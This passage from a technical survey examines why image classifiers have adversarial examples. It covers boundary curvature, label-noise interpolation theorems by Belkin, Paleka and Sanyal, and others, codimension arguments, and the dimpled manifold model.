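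He et al. moved away from each CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions and recorded where the label first changed, checking at intervals of about 0.43 in L2 distance. For MNIST they used 1,568 directions, which cover every dimension both ways. Around adversarial examples made with the smallest possible change, the boundary with the original class was very close in most directions. A flat boundary can be reached in only half of all directions, so the boundary must curve around these examples to some extent. This gives the pocket conjecture some support, at least at the edge of the misclassified region.

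A slightly larger adversarial change can make the wrong label survive random noise. He and colleagues used a defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The noise shifts each brightness value at random by up to 5.1 of the 255 steps, so its L2 length is about 0.64. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the vote gave the correct label for 93% of unaltered test images, so most random directions don't lead to a wrong label at that distance. It also restored the correct label for 71% of the minimal adversarial examples, whose changes had an average L2 length of about 0.18. He and colleagues then designed an attack that searches for points where the wrong label survives noise. Its changes had an average length of about 0.25, and the vote restored the correct label for only 5% of the resulting examples.

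The misclassified regions therefore seem to widen soon after the boundary. Like the noise tests by Tabacof and Valle, these results do not rule out thin layers. He and colleagues stopped at the first change of label in each direction, so we cannot tell from their distances whether the original label returns farther out.

### The few directions that matter

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of decision boundaries in two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and the larger Network-in-Network (NiN). They found the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 images and computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The great majority were close to zero. The boundary bent noticeably in a small number of directions, which were largely the same from image to image. Directions computed from 100 training images also had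 unusually high curvature near images not used in the calculation.

Flat boundaries do not by themselves exclude oscillation. The pages of a closed book are all flat, but a needle pushed through the cover crosses hundreds of them. A more useful part of this study, for the present question, compares the directions of high curvature with the directions of various changes. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions in which the boundaries curved most and calculated how much of each kind of change lay within them, as a fraction of its L2 length:

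| Change | LeNet | NiN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Random noise has no preferred direction, so the expected fraction of its length in the 200 curved directions is √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26, close to the measured value. Adversarial changes are concentrated in these directions, and noise confined to them caused far more errors than noise outside them. The differences between photographs lie mostly outside these directions.

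This weakens some of the evidence against oscillation. A line from one photograph to another runs mainly in directions that have little effect on the network's output, so the label should seldom change along it. The same applies to the planes through three photographs that Somepalli and colleagues used. A fair test has to follow the directions to which the output is sensitive.

For several networks and datasets, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, averaged the curvature of each class's boundary over many images to find the directions in which it bends most. They then moved test images forwards and backwards along these directions by varying amounts and plotted the class scores. Typically a score was roughly symmetrical about some point and rose or fell steadily on either side of it, whereas short-range oscillation would have made it go up and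 down repeatedly. In one example from NiN, adding a faint diamond-stripe pattern to a photograph of a deer raised the frog score until the network labelled the deer "frog", and much the same happened with other starting images. The share of images that had crossed into the target class kept growing as the change became larger. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect.

Because of the symmetry, moving far enough in either direction along the stripe pattern leads to "frog". A line through the deer image can therefore run from frog to deer and back to frog. This single return to an earlier label needs only a curved boundary. Many returns would need a score that keeps reversing, which Jetley and colleagues did not see. Their evidence is much broader than the scan of a single 4, but they chose the directions by averaging over images, and an attack fitted to one image usually needs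 a smaller change than these shared patterns do. The test could miss fine structure specific to one image.

Jetley and colleagues also found that networks depend for their accuracy on the same directions that make them vulnerable. Suppressing a network's response to these directions makes it harder to attack but less accurate. This bears on the first premise of the hypothesis as well as the second. Training appears to have shaped the vulnerable directions most, whereas it would have had no reason to shape them if adversarial examples came from regions where the data did not constrain the function.

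### Fragmentation in networks that barely fit their data

The best evidence for oscillation in trained networks comes from Somepalli and colleagues, who use that word. They found that the class regions of a ResNet-18 break into many fragments when the network is just wide enough to fit its training data, especially if some labels are wrong (see the previous section). They compare the effect to the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear next to a sudden jump when a sum of smooth waves approximates it. This is close to the mechanism the hypothesis requires, in which fitting certain points disturbs the function between them.

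They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data at a low learning rate, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain the fragments. The fragments also appear in planes through three correctly labelled photographs, even when all three belong to the same class and a single label would be expected to cover most of the plane. At the critical width, the network gives mislabelled training images their wrong labels, but these images lie right next to a boundary. At the standard width, they lie well inside their own smooth-edged regions.

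Fragmentation also varies with network design. Somepalli and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels and found considerably more complex and fragmented regions in a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, than in convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the image. So a network can have irregular regions without wrong labels or a critical width, and oscillation might play a larger role in explaining adversarial examples in fully connected networks.

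In the convolutional networks most common in CIFAR-10 research, attacks still succeed at widths where the fragments have disappeared, which remains a problem for the hypothesis. Somepalli and colleagues were trying to explain errors on unaltered test images. The fragments do seem to matter for those errors, because the error rate peaks at nearly the same width as the number of fragments and falls as the regions become smoother.

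Somepalli and colleagues also tested another explanation for the fall in test error. A network that fits a wrong label has to put some region with that label around the image, and perhaps these regions shrink in wider networks and so contain fewer test images. For 5,000 images, they estimated the distance from each image to the edge of its class region in ten random directions, using a bisection search that repeatedly halves the interval containing a change of label. If a line crosses several boundaries, the search can find any of them, so the distances are least reliable where the regions are most fragmented. Beyond the critical width, the typical distance grew as the networks became wider, both overall and for the images with wrong labels. The regions around the wrong labels were growing while the test error fell, so shrinking regions cannot explain the fall.

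## Fitting every training label while staying close to Bayes-optimal

Wrong training labels broke up the class regions most severely in the networks of Somepalli and colleagues, and the most exact version of the oscillation hypothesis also starts from them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and be almost as accurate as possible on new inputs, yet still make errors close to every point where data occur. They proposed this as a mechanism for adversarial examples. In high dimension, however, the theorem takes effect only with training sets far larger than any that exist, and experiments suggest that wrong labels account for only part of the vulnerability of trained networks.

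### The best possible classifier

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the probability that an input x has the label 1. This probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because an image is ambiguous or because people sometimes mislabel it. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 where p(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. No other rule has a lower average error, but even this one makes errors when labels are uncertain. If every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the Bayes-optimal classifier's predictions differ from about 10% of the labels in a test set.

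A training label is noisy if it differs from the Bayes-optimal answer. An interpolating classifier fits every training label exactly, so it disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier at every noisy training point. Statisticians long regarded interpolation as a sign of a bad method, and Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook that dismisses one procedure because it might interpolate the data. A good method should at least be consistent, meaning that its probability of disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal classifier on a new input falls to zero as the training set grows.

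The nearest-neighbour rule, the oldest interpolating method, gives each input the label of the closest training point, and it is not consistent. If 10% of labels are wrong in every region of input space, the rule's answer disagrees with the test label when either the training label or the test label is wrong, but not both. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and more data cannot reduce it to 10%, the lowest possible error. In general, the rule's error on very large training sets is at most twice the lowest possible.

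Other interpolating methods do much better. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes experiments with kernel machines, which score an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. One common type came very close to the lowest possible error even when it exactly fitted training data in which up to 80% of the labels had been replaced with random ones.

### One wrong corner of a simplex

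Belkin and colleagues use a method called simplicial interpolation to explain how this can happen. It joins the training points into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and shapes with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. Inside a simplex, the score is a weighted average of the labels at the corners. Each corner's weight falls steadily from 1 at that corner to 0 on the opposite face. The method predicts 1 if the score is above 1/2.

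If the right answer is 0 everywhere in a simplex but one corner is wrongly labelled 1, the score at any point is the weight of that corner, and the method errs where this weight is above 1/2. The region where it errs is a copy of the simplex at the wrongly labelled corner, with every length halved, so in d dimensions it takes up 1/2^d of the volume. That is a quarter of a triangle, about a thousandth of a ten-dimensional simplex and about a millionth of a twenty-dimensional one. The nearest-neighbour rule would err on roughly 1/d of the simplex.

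The gap between simplicial interpolation's error and the lowest possible error therefore shrinks as the dimension rises, which is unusual. The gap is at most of order 1/√d in general, and it is exponentially small in d if p(x) is bounded away from 1/2. The method isn't consistent in any fixed dimension, because more data makes the simplices smaller but doesn't change the fraction of each one that is misclassified when a corner has the wrong label.

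The spoiled region has a tiny volume, but in every dimension it reaches halfway along each edge that leaves the wrong corner. Its distance from a typical point depends on the size of the simplex. If all the edges have length L, the shortest route from the centre to the spoiled region runs straight towards the wrong corner and covers just under half the distance to it, or about 0.35L in high dimension. A step of 0.5, the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, would be enough only if the edges were no longer than about 1.4, but two unrelated photographs are typically about 20 apart. High dimension thus makes the errors unlikely to show up in an ordinary test set, without bringing them closer to the typical image. Only more data can do that, by shrinking the simplices.

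### Errors close to every point

Belkin and colleagues also constructed an interpolating rule that is consistent in every dimension. It averages the labels of the k nearest training points, with weights that grow without limit as the distance goes to zero. At a training point, that point's own label outweighs all the others, so the rule fits it exactly, but a short distance away the other neighbours' labels together outweigh it.

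For example, suppose a mislabelled point lies at distance r from an input, a hundred correctly labelled points lie at distance 1, and the weights are 1/distance². The rule predicts the wrong label only if 1/r² is greater than 100, which means r is less than 0.1. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has one ten-billionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1. As the training set grows, the rule can use more neighbours, and the wrong region around each mislabelled point shrinks relative to the spacing of the data.

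Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any consistent interpolating classifier. It requires that the data have positive density throughout a closed, bounded region Ω, and that p(x) is never exactly 0 or 1, so that a wrong label is possible everywhere. Let Aₙ be the set of points where the classifier, trained on n examples, disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one. Consistency means that the probability of Aₙ goes to zero as n grows. Yet for any distance ε > 0 and any confidence level below 100%, once n is large enough, every point of Ω lies within 2ε of Aₙ with at least that confidence.

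1. Cover Ω with a finite number M of balls of radius ε. This is possible because Ω is closed and bounded.
2. A random training example has a positive chance of landing in any given ball with a wrong label. Let a be the smallest of these M chances.
3. The chance that none of the n examples does so for a given ball is at most (1 − a)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−an). The chance that this happens for at least one of the balls is at most M × e^(−an), which goes to zero as n grows.
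4. Once every ball contains a mislabelled training point, the classifier reproduces all those wrong labels, because it interpolates. These training points therefore belong to Aₙ.
5. Any point of Ω is within ε of the centre of some ball, and so is that ball's mislabelled point. The two are at most 2ε apart.

The third step gives the sample size. With 100 balls that are equally likely to receive a training point and 1% wrong labels, a is 0.0001. To be 95% sure that every ball holds a mislabelled point, we need 100 × e^(−n/10,000) to be at most 0.05, which takes about 76,000 examples.

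None of these steps uses consistency, which only makes the errors rare. The nearest-neighbour rule also has errors close to every point, though it makes more of them. The theorem also corrects the pocket conjecture's comparison with the rational numbers, which cannot hold for a single network. In a sequence of classifiers trained on more and more data, the errors can come within any chosen distance of every point.

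Surprisingly, this means that more data brings the errors closer. Belkin and colleagues mention an even stranger result for a related interpolating method. As the training set grows, its prediction at any fixed point almost surely never converges, and it misclassifies the point infinitely many times. They expect their own methods to behave similarly.

Real networks may not satisfy the assumption of consistency. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a fixed dimension and for a range of smoothness measures, even the smoothest function that fits all the noisy training data does not satisfy it. The function's average error stays above the lowest possible error by at least a fixed amount, however much data there is. The same is true of every other fitting function whose smoothness measure is within a constant factor of the best. A smooth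 function takes some distance to recover after passing through a noisy point, so the affected neighbourhoods never become negligible. These functions would still have errors close to every point, but the errors would no longer be rare.

Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a proof that some two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and remain close to optimal. The proof requires the input dimension to exceed roughly n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, this is about 27 billion, ignoring constant factors, whereas CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions.

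### Raisins in bread

Belkin later compared such a classifier to raisin bread. The bread is the part of the space where the interpolating classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and the raisins are small regions of error around the mislabelled training points. As the training set grows, raisins appear near every point in the loaf, but their total share of it shrinks toward zero. A targeted search can therefore find an error near an input even though a random change would usually miss it.

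The regions where the classifier is wrong are isolated, and most short lines miss them altogether. Their spacing depends on where the labelling mistakes happened to fall, so there is no wavelength, unlike in a regular oscillation. If an attacker kept going in the same direction after a successful attack, the correct label should return on the far side of the wrong region and then usually stay.

The errors also have a different cause. In Belkin's account, they arise at training points where training has fixed the output at the wrong value, while the function between those points is nearly always right. The theorem thus gives the hypothesis's conclusion, that errors are rare but close to every input, without its first two premises. It also applies only to Ω, where the data have positive density.

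Belkin did not present the raisins as a complete explanation. He thought it plausible that several mathematical effects combine to produce adversarial examples.

### How many wrong labels the argument needs

A single mislabelled training point at the centre of a ball of radius 1 is within distance 1 of every point in the ball. Halving that distance to 1/2 takes at least 2^d mislabelled points in d dimensions, because balls of radius 1/2 around those points must cover the larger ball, and each has only 1/2^d of its volume. In 20 dimensions, 2^d is about a million. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 10^925, and if 1% of the labels are wrong, the training set must be a hundred times larger than that.

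Paleka and Sanyal (2023), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, made the dependence on sample size explicit. Let C be any bounded, closed part of the input space, μ the share of the data distribution inside it, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability q. If the number of training examples is at least

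(8N / μq) × log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels exactly has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 against changes of size ρ. The proof discards the balls that contain very little data. Those that remain hold at least half of the probability in C, and with this many examples each of them almost certainly receives a mislabelled point.

For MNIST digits and an L-infinity limit of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the required training set has about 10^784 examples. This estimate is rough. About 10^548 cubes with sides of 0.2 would cover the input space, but a training set of that size is also unattainable. Yet experiments with 50,000 digits already show a strong effect of label noise.

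Both counts assume that the data fill the whole cube, but photographs don't. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, for instance, which alone rules out nearly all of the cube. If the photographs and the mislabelled images all lay on the same surface with only k dimensions, the size of the cover would depend on k instead of 3,072.

Even so, k would have to be very small. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, there would be 500 mislabelled images. Photographs that are typically 20 apart lie about 14 from their average. Covering a k-dimensional ball of radius 14 takes at least 28^k balls of radius 0.5, and this number is below 500 only if k is less than 2. This calculation assumes the photographs are evenly spread, but real ones form clusters, which make the attacker's task easier. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem allows for clusters, since C can be a small region that holds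 a large share of the data.

Paleka and Sanyal reached a similar figure from measurements on a DenseNet-121, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly altered labels. At a noise rate of 70%, an L-infinity limit of 0.001 was enough to produce an adversarial error of 80%. At a noise rate of 10%, the same error required a limit of 0.004. If covering explained the effect, a sevenfold drop in the number of wrong labels should raise the required distance by a factor of 7^(1/k), where k is the dimension. The observed factor was 4, which makes k about 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal call a dimension below 2 unrealistic for CIFAR-10.

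A sharper theorem of the same kind cannot close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal prove this with points spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, where the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it gives the wrong label. In high dimension, random points on the sphere are far apart, so hardly any test point has a training point within 1/4 of it. The adversarial error goes to zero as d grows, even with 1.01^d training examples, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072. Fitting wrong labels therefore doesn't necessarily make a classifier vulnerable at realistic sample sizes.

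### How a network spreads a wrong label

If a few wrong labels do make networks vulnerable, part of the reason must be how networks extend a label from a training point to its surroundings. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that all lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier makes an error only in an extremely short interval around each mislabelled point, so very few other points are at risk. Another assigns the wrong label to a T-shaped region around each mislabelled point. The stem is narrow where it meets the line, so it hardly reduces accuracy on ordinary data. But the crossbar is wide and lies just above the line, so every correctly labelled point beneath it is vulnerable to a small upward step. Both classifiers fit the same data and the same wrong labels, but only the second has a large adversarial error.

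The T shapes come closer to the original hypothesis than the raisins do, because the errors lie in an unseen region away from the data, but there is no oscillation. The crossbar is one broad region, and it is wide because the classifier tends to vary more smoothly away from the data. Paleka and Sanyal cite Somepalli and colleagues for evidence that networks behave this way, but offer the T shapes as an illustration, not an exact account of real networks. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, label noise causes vulnerability at sample sizes that grow only polynomially with the dimension and the number of hidden units.

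### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, directly tested the link between label noise and vulnerability. In their simplest experiment, they took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them. They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a four-layer network. When the noise in the pictures was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and it remained accurate under attack. When the noise was strong, the network fitted every label. At some label-flipping rates, its error on unaltered test pictures then stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose steeply.

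They also projected the network's internal representation of the images onto a plane. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples, as the basin picture predicts. After 20 training iterations, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the flipped ones, there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160, when it had fitted all the labels. This is the best direct evidence for basins in a trained network, although data built from two pictures are concentrated in a way that real photographs are not. The overall result was similar on the full MNIST dataset, where the error under attack grew much faster than the ordinary test error as the share of random labels rose.

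Adversarial training appears to leave some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training digits. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. Avoiding some wrong labels may contribute to the second network's robustness, but it still memorised most of them. If the training set was the standard 60,000 digits, about 9,000 had random labels, and the network reproduced roughly 8,000 of these.

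MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain genuine labelling mistakes. Sanyal and colleagues found several by eye, and their adversarially trained networks fitted none of them, while ordinary networks fitted them all. The adversarially trained networks also failed on unusual but correctly labelled images, which lowered their accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes of up to 1 fitted 86.03% of the CIFAR-10 training images and classified 81.62% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.98% and 95.25% for ordinary training.

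Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic clusters of points with no label noise. The networks learned boundaries that were simpler than robustness required and ran very close to some of the clusters. The nearest-neighbour rule also fits every training label, but its boundary was farther from the clusters. They also used CIFAR-100, whose images each have a fine label and a coarse one. A network trained on the fine classes, with its scores then summed within each coarse class, had lower adversarial error at every tested perturbation size than a network trained only on the coarse classes. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that label noise and the representations networks learn both cause adversarial vulnerability.

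Most of the theory assumes uniform label noise, which is equally likely to mislabel any training example. Paleka and Sanyal proved that this noise is nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning, in which an adversary places the mislabelled points where they do the most damage. If the changes to the input can be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise is guaranteed to cause at least half as much adversarial error as poisoning.

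Paleka and Sanyal found that human labeling mistakes made networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples than the same rate of uniform label noise did, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on versions of these datasets in which each image's label was the majority vote of three human annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They compared these networks with others trained on the original labels or on uniform noise, using L-infinity perturbations limited to between 0.001 and 0.01, or up to about two and a half brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted all the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

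The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal measured how much a network's performance on a training image depended on having trained on that image, and this memorisation score was higher for images that annotators had mislabelled. Errors in the region around an unusual image affect few other images, because few lie near it. This pattern of mislabelling also weakens the case for applying Theorem 5.1 to photographs, since the theorem requires wrong labels to be possible everywhere, including around clear images.

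The result makes it unlikely that wrong labels are the main cause of adversarial examples in ordinary networks. Raising the share of wrong labels to 9% hardly changed the network's robustness, and ordinary networks trained on the original labels misclassify almost every image when perturbations are limited to the usual 8/255.

### Exact fitting without wrong labels

Fitting the training data exactly can make a classifier less robust to attack even when all the labels are correct (*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, 2021). In some of the paper's experiments, flipping enough labels prevented the classifier from fitting every training example with the required safety margin, and its error under attack fell below that of the classifier trained on correct labels. The experimenters do not recommend flipping labels as a defence.

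Fitting wrong labels does not always ruin robustness either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Chen and colleagues that adversarial training can bring linear classifiers close to the lowest possible error, both with and without attacks, if the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and the adversarial changes to the inputs are moderate in size.

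### The price of exact fitting in regression

The most general result on the cost of interpolation concerns regression, where the aim is to predict a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider training values of the form

y = f*(x) + noise,

where f* is an unknown smooth function on a d-dimensional cube and the noise follows a Gaussian distribution. An attacker may move each new input by up to r, and the loss is the largest resulting squared error. Peng and Yang derive minimax rates, which describe how the best possible method performs on the hardest function in the class.

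Without an attacker, interpolation does not affect the rate. The best interpolating methods improve with more data as quickly as the best methods overall. With an attacker, and assuming that the slope of f* is bounded, the best method overall has a loss of order

r² + n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness of f*. The r² term is unavoidable because f* itself changes over the distance r, and the other term is the usual error from having limited data. Interpolating methods pay a third cost: the largest squared noise among the training points within r of the input, averaged over inputs. The attacker only has to move the input to the training point with the worst noise, where an interpolating method reproduces that noise exactly.

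This extra loss depends on n × r^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within the attacker's reach. While that number is small, the extra loss is of the same order. Once it reaches about 1, the loss no longer goes to zero. Beyond that, the loss grows like log(n × r^d), because the largest of many random errors grows with their number. Adding training data while r stays fixed therefore makes the best interpolating method worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A method can avoid the extra loss by leaving gaps between its predictions and the training values, provided the allowed gap grows at least as fast as a suitable multiple of √(log n).

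Their simulations show the curse. They compared a weighted method similar to that of Belkin and colleagues, which fits the data exactly, with a standard smoothing method that does not interpolate. For the function x + cos(3x) on the interval from −2 to 2, with r = 0.1, they increased the number of training points from 80 to 300. The median loss of the weighted method rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while that of the smoothing method fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

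They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the network's ordinary test error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, from 0.595 to 0.681. Over the same period, its error under attack (r = 0.1) more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, although the results varied a good deal between random splits of the data. When the network used all the available inputs, continued training raised the error under attack by less.

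Peng and Yang expected this, since a space with more dimensions leaves more room between training points. They still conclude that no network of any architecture can be optimally robust if it fits noisy data almost exactly. This is correct about rates in a fixed dimension, but it implies little about networks for photographs. The harm becomes severe when r is of order n^(−1/d), which is about 0.003 for 300 points in one dimension but 0.996, almost the full width of the cube, for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions. If CIFAR-10's training images were spread evenly over the cube, the expected number within 8/255 of a given test image would be about 10^(−3,689). Real photographs lie closer together than that, so, as with Theorem 5.1, how much the result matters in practice depends on how tightly they cluster and how far a network spreads the influence of each training point.

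## What optimality says about regions without data

The oscillation hypothesis starts from the premise that training constrains a network's output only near the training data. This is true in one respect, because a classifier's average error depends only on inputs that occur. Two classifiers can therefore both be Bayes-optimal and still disagree about every input outside the support of the data distribution. Experiments with artificial images also show that networks can make most of their adversarial errors just outside the support. But most of the ways a function can be wrong there involve no oscillation.

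### What the average error leaves open

Let p(x) again be the probability that input x has label 1 rather than 0. Answering 0 at x is wrong with probability p(x), and answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so the worse answer's error probability is higher by |2p(x) − 1|. A rule's average error exceeds the lowest possible error by the average of this difference over the data distribution, counting it as zero wherever the rule gives the better answer. Inputs that never occur add nothing to the average, so an optimal rule can give them any labels.

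Suppose that inputs are points (s, t) in a plane, but that all the data lie on the line t = 0, between s = −1 and s = 1. A person labels a point A if s is positive and B if s is negative, whatever t is. Here are three rules that make no errors on the data:

- The upright rule answers A if s > 0, as the person does.
- The tilted rule answers A if 0.1s + 0.9t > 0, so its boundary runs nearly parallel to the data.
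- The striped rule agrees with the upright rule near t = 0, but reverses its answer each time t changes by another 0.01.

At the point (1, 0), the upright rule gives the same label after any step shorter than 1. A step of 0.11 is enough to make the tilted rule wrong, and a step of about 0.005 is enough for the striped rule, which is the only one of the three that oscillates. All three rules are possible because data is missing, and they have the same average error.

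In practice, regions with very little data are much like empty ones. If a rule is wrong in a region that contains one photograph in a million, its average error rises by at most one in a million. A test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of including any from that region.

### Optimal or not, with or without gaps

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) work out, in four cases, when an optimal classifier can have adversarial examples. They compare a trained classifier with a person, who can also call an input meaningless. An input counts as an adversarial example only if the person gives it the same label as the original. The data "exhaust" the input space if every input outside their support is meaningless to the person.

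If the classifier is optimal and the data cover the whole input space, there are no adversarial examples. Suppose each input is a single brightness value between 0 and 1, all values occur in the data, and people call anything above 0.5 "bright". An optimal classifier must also put its boundary at 0.5, so any change in brightness that changes its answer also changes people's answer.

An optimal classifier can have adversarial examples in regions without data. The tilted rule is an example, and Petersen and Zech use a version of it. They also prove that when the person's rule and the classifier are both linear, a correctly classified point has an adversarial example whenever it is farther from the person's boundary than from the classifier's. For the tilted rule at (1, 0), these distances are 1 and 0.11.

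If the data fill the whole plane and the classifier answers A when s + 0.1t > 0, it is not quite optimal and errs in two thin wedges between its boundary and the person's. Correctly classified points beside a wedge have adversarial examples very close by, while points far from the wedges do not. The errors around mislabelled training points in Belkin and colleagues' theorem also lie where the data have positive density. But an imperfect classifier need not have any adversarial examples. If the data form separate clusters with wide gaps of meaningless inputs between them, the classifier could mislabel one whole cluster without any small step from a point in the other clusters causing an error.

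Finally, the classifier may be imperfect and the data may leave gaps. The rule "A if 0.1(s − 0.2) + 0.9t > 0" mislabels the data between s = 0 and s = 0.2. Starting from (0.25, 0), reaching an error takes a step of just over 0.05 along the data line, but only about 0.006 away from it.

Image classifiers belong in this last group. They make errors on ordinary test photographs. A photograph with a computed pattern added is not an image a camera would produce, although people still recognise what it shows. Petersen and Zech say that everything is possible in this case.

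A network can still be robust when its training data leaves gaps, though. For any two-class training set without contradictory labels, Petersen and Zech show that some ReLU network labels every training image correctly and has no adversarial example closer to a training image than half the smallest distance between the two classes. The network's width is on the order of the number of images times the number of input dimensions, or about 150 million units for a training set as large as CIFAR-10's. The proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a network.

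### Directions that leave the data surface

Researchers often think of photographs as points on a curved surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than D. The codimension of the surface is D − k, the number of independent directions that lead off it. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, and a thread has codimension 2.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a major reason adversarial examples are so common. To resist changes of up to ε, a classifier has to be correct at every point within ε of the data surface. These points form a tube with all D dimensions of the input space, while the surface has only k, so a training set can cover the surface well and still cover very little of the tube.

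Their Theorem 5 limits how much of the tube a classifier covers by being right within ε of every training image. Suppose the surface is two-dimensional and discs of radius ε around the training images have the same total area as the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, balls of radius ε around those images then fill at most 1/1,536 of the tube. With a ten-dimensional surface, the same calculation gives about one part in 70 trillion. The fractions are this small because nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, which a ball reaches only directly above its centre.

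To test how codimension affects trained networks, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell drew 1,000 points from each of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They embedded the plane containing the circles in spaces of increasing dimension. The best possible boundary is a distance of 1 from both circles in any number of dimensions, but the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose.

Most of the adversarial changes pointed away from the circles. The table shows how many were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, along with the share to expect if the directions were random:

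| Codimension | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial changes | 88% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Random directions | 11% | 41% | 92% | over 99% |

At low codimension, adversarial changes clearly tend to point off the circle. At codimension 500, almost any direction points off the circle, and adversarial changes are slightly less perpendicular to it than random ones. A near-right angle between an adversarial change and the data surface is therefore weak evidence about real images, which have thousands of directions off the surface.

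The circles are also a pure case of premise 1. The extra coordinates are zero in every training example, so the loss has zero slope with respect to the first-layer weights that multiply them. Unless training also penalises large weights, these weights keep their random starting values. The network has learned nothing about the extra directions, but moving an input along them still changes the network's scores.

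Other classifiers handle the same gaps much better. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two flat data surfaces a distance of 2 apart and trained the nearest-neighbour rule on 450 points. The rule resisted every attack they tried, at every codimension. A point directly above a surface is closest to the training points beneath it, so the rule gives it their label. Adversarially trained networks were less robust, even with 6,498 training points.

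On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour rule was also 78% accurate on adversarial digits that had reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule succeeded, but some of the altered digits began to look like the class the rule assigned them. High codimension gives an attacker many directions to try, but whether they lead to errors depends on how the classifier labels points off the surface.

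### A boundary that clings to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes that networks extend their labels in roughly the way the tilted rule does. Imagine red and blue clusters of training images on a flat sheet halfway up a room. In this model, the boundary between the colours is a second sheet that almost coincides with the first, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than a set of vertical walls between them. An adversarial change moves an image straight down or up through the boundary, which explains why the change need not resemble anything from the other class. The region beyond the boundary is vast and has a single label, whereas the oscillation hypothesis predicts many layers of alternating labels.

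The model divides training into two phases. In the first, which Shamir and colleagues call the clinging phase, the boundary starts in a random position, perhaps well above the data sheet, with both colours on the same side. Only the misclassified clusters pull on it, and they all pull it towards the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, small dents in the boundary put each cluster on its correct side. On this account, training shapes the function off the data surface, because the network uses the spare directions to fit the labels. That goes against premise 1, at least close to the data.

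Small networks trained on points in a square or a cube visibly went through both phases. Nobody can draw the boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, and we cannot infer the boundary's shape from a fall in distance.

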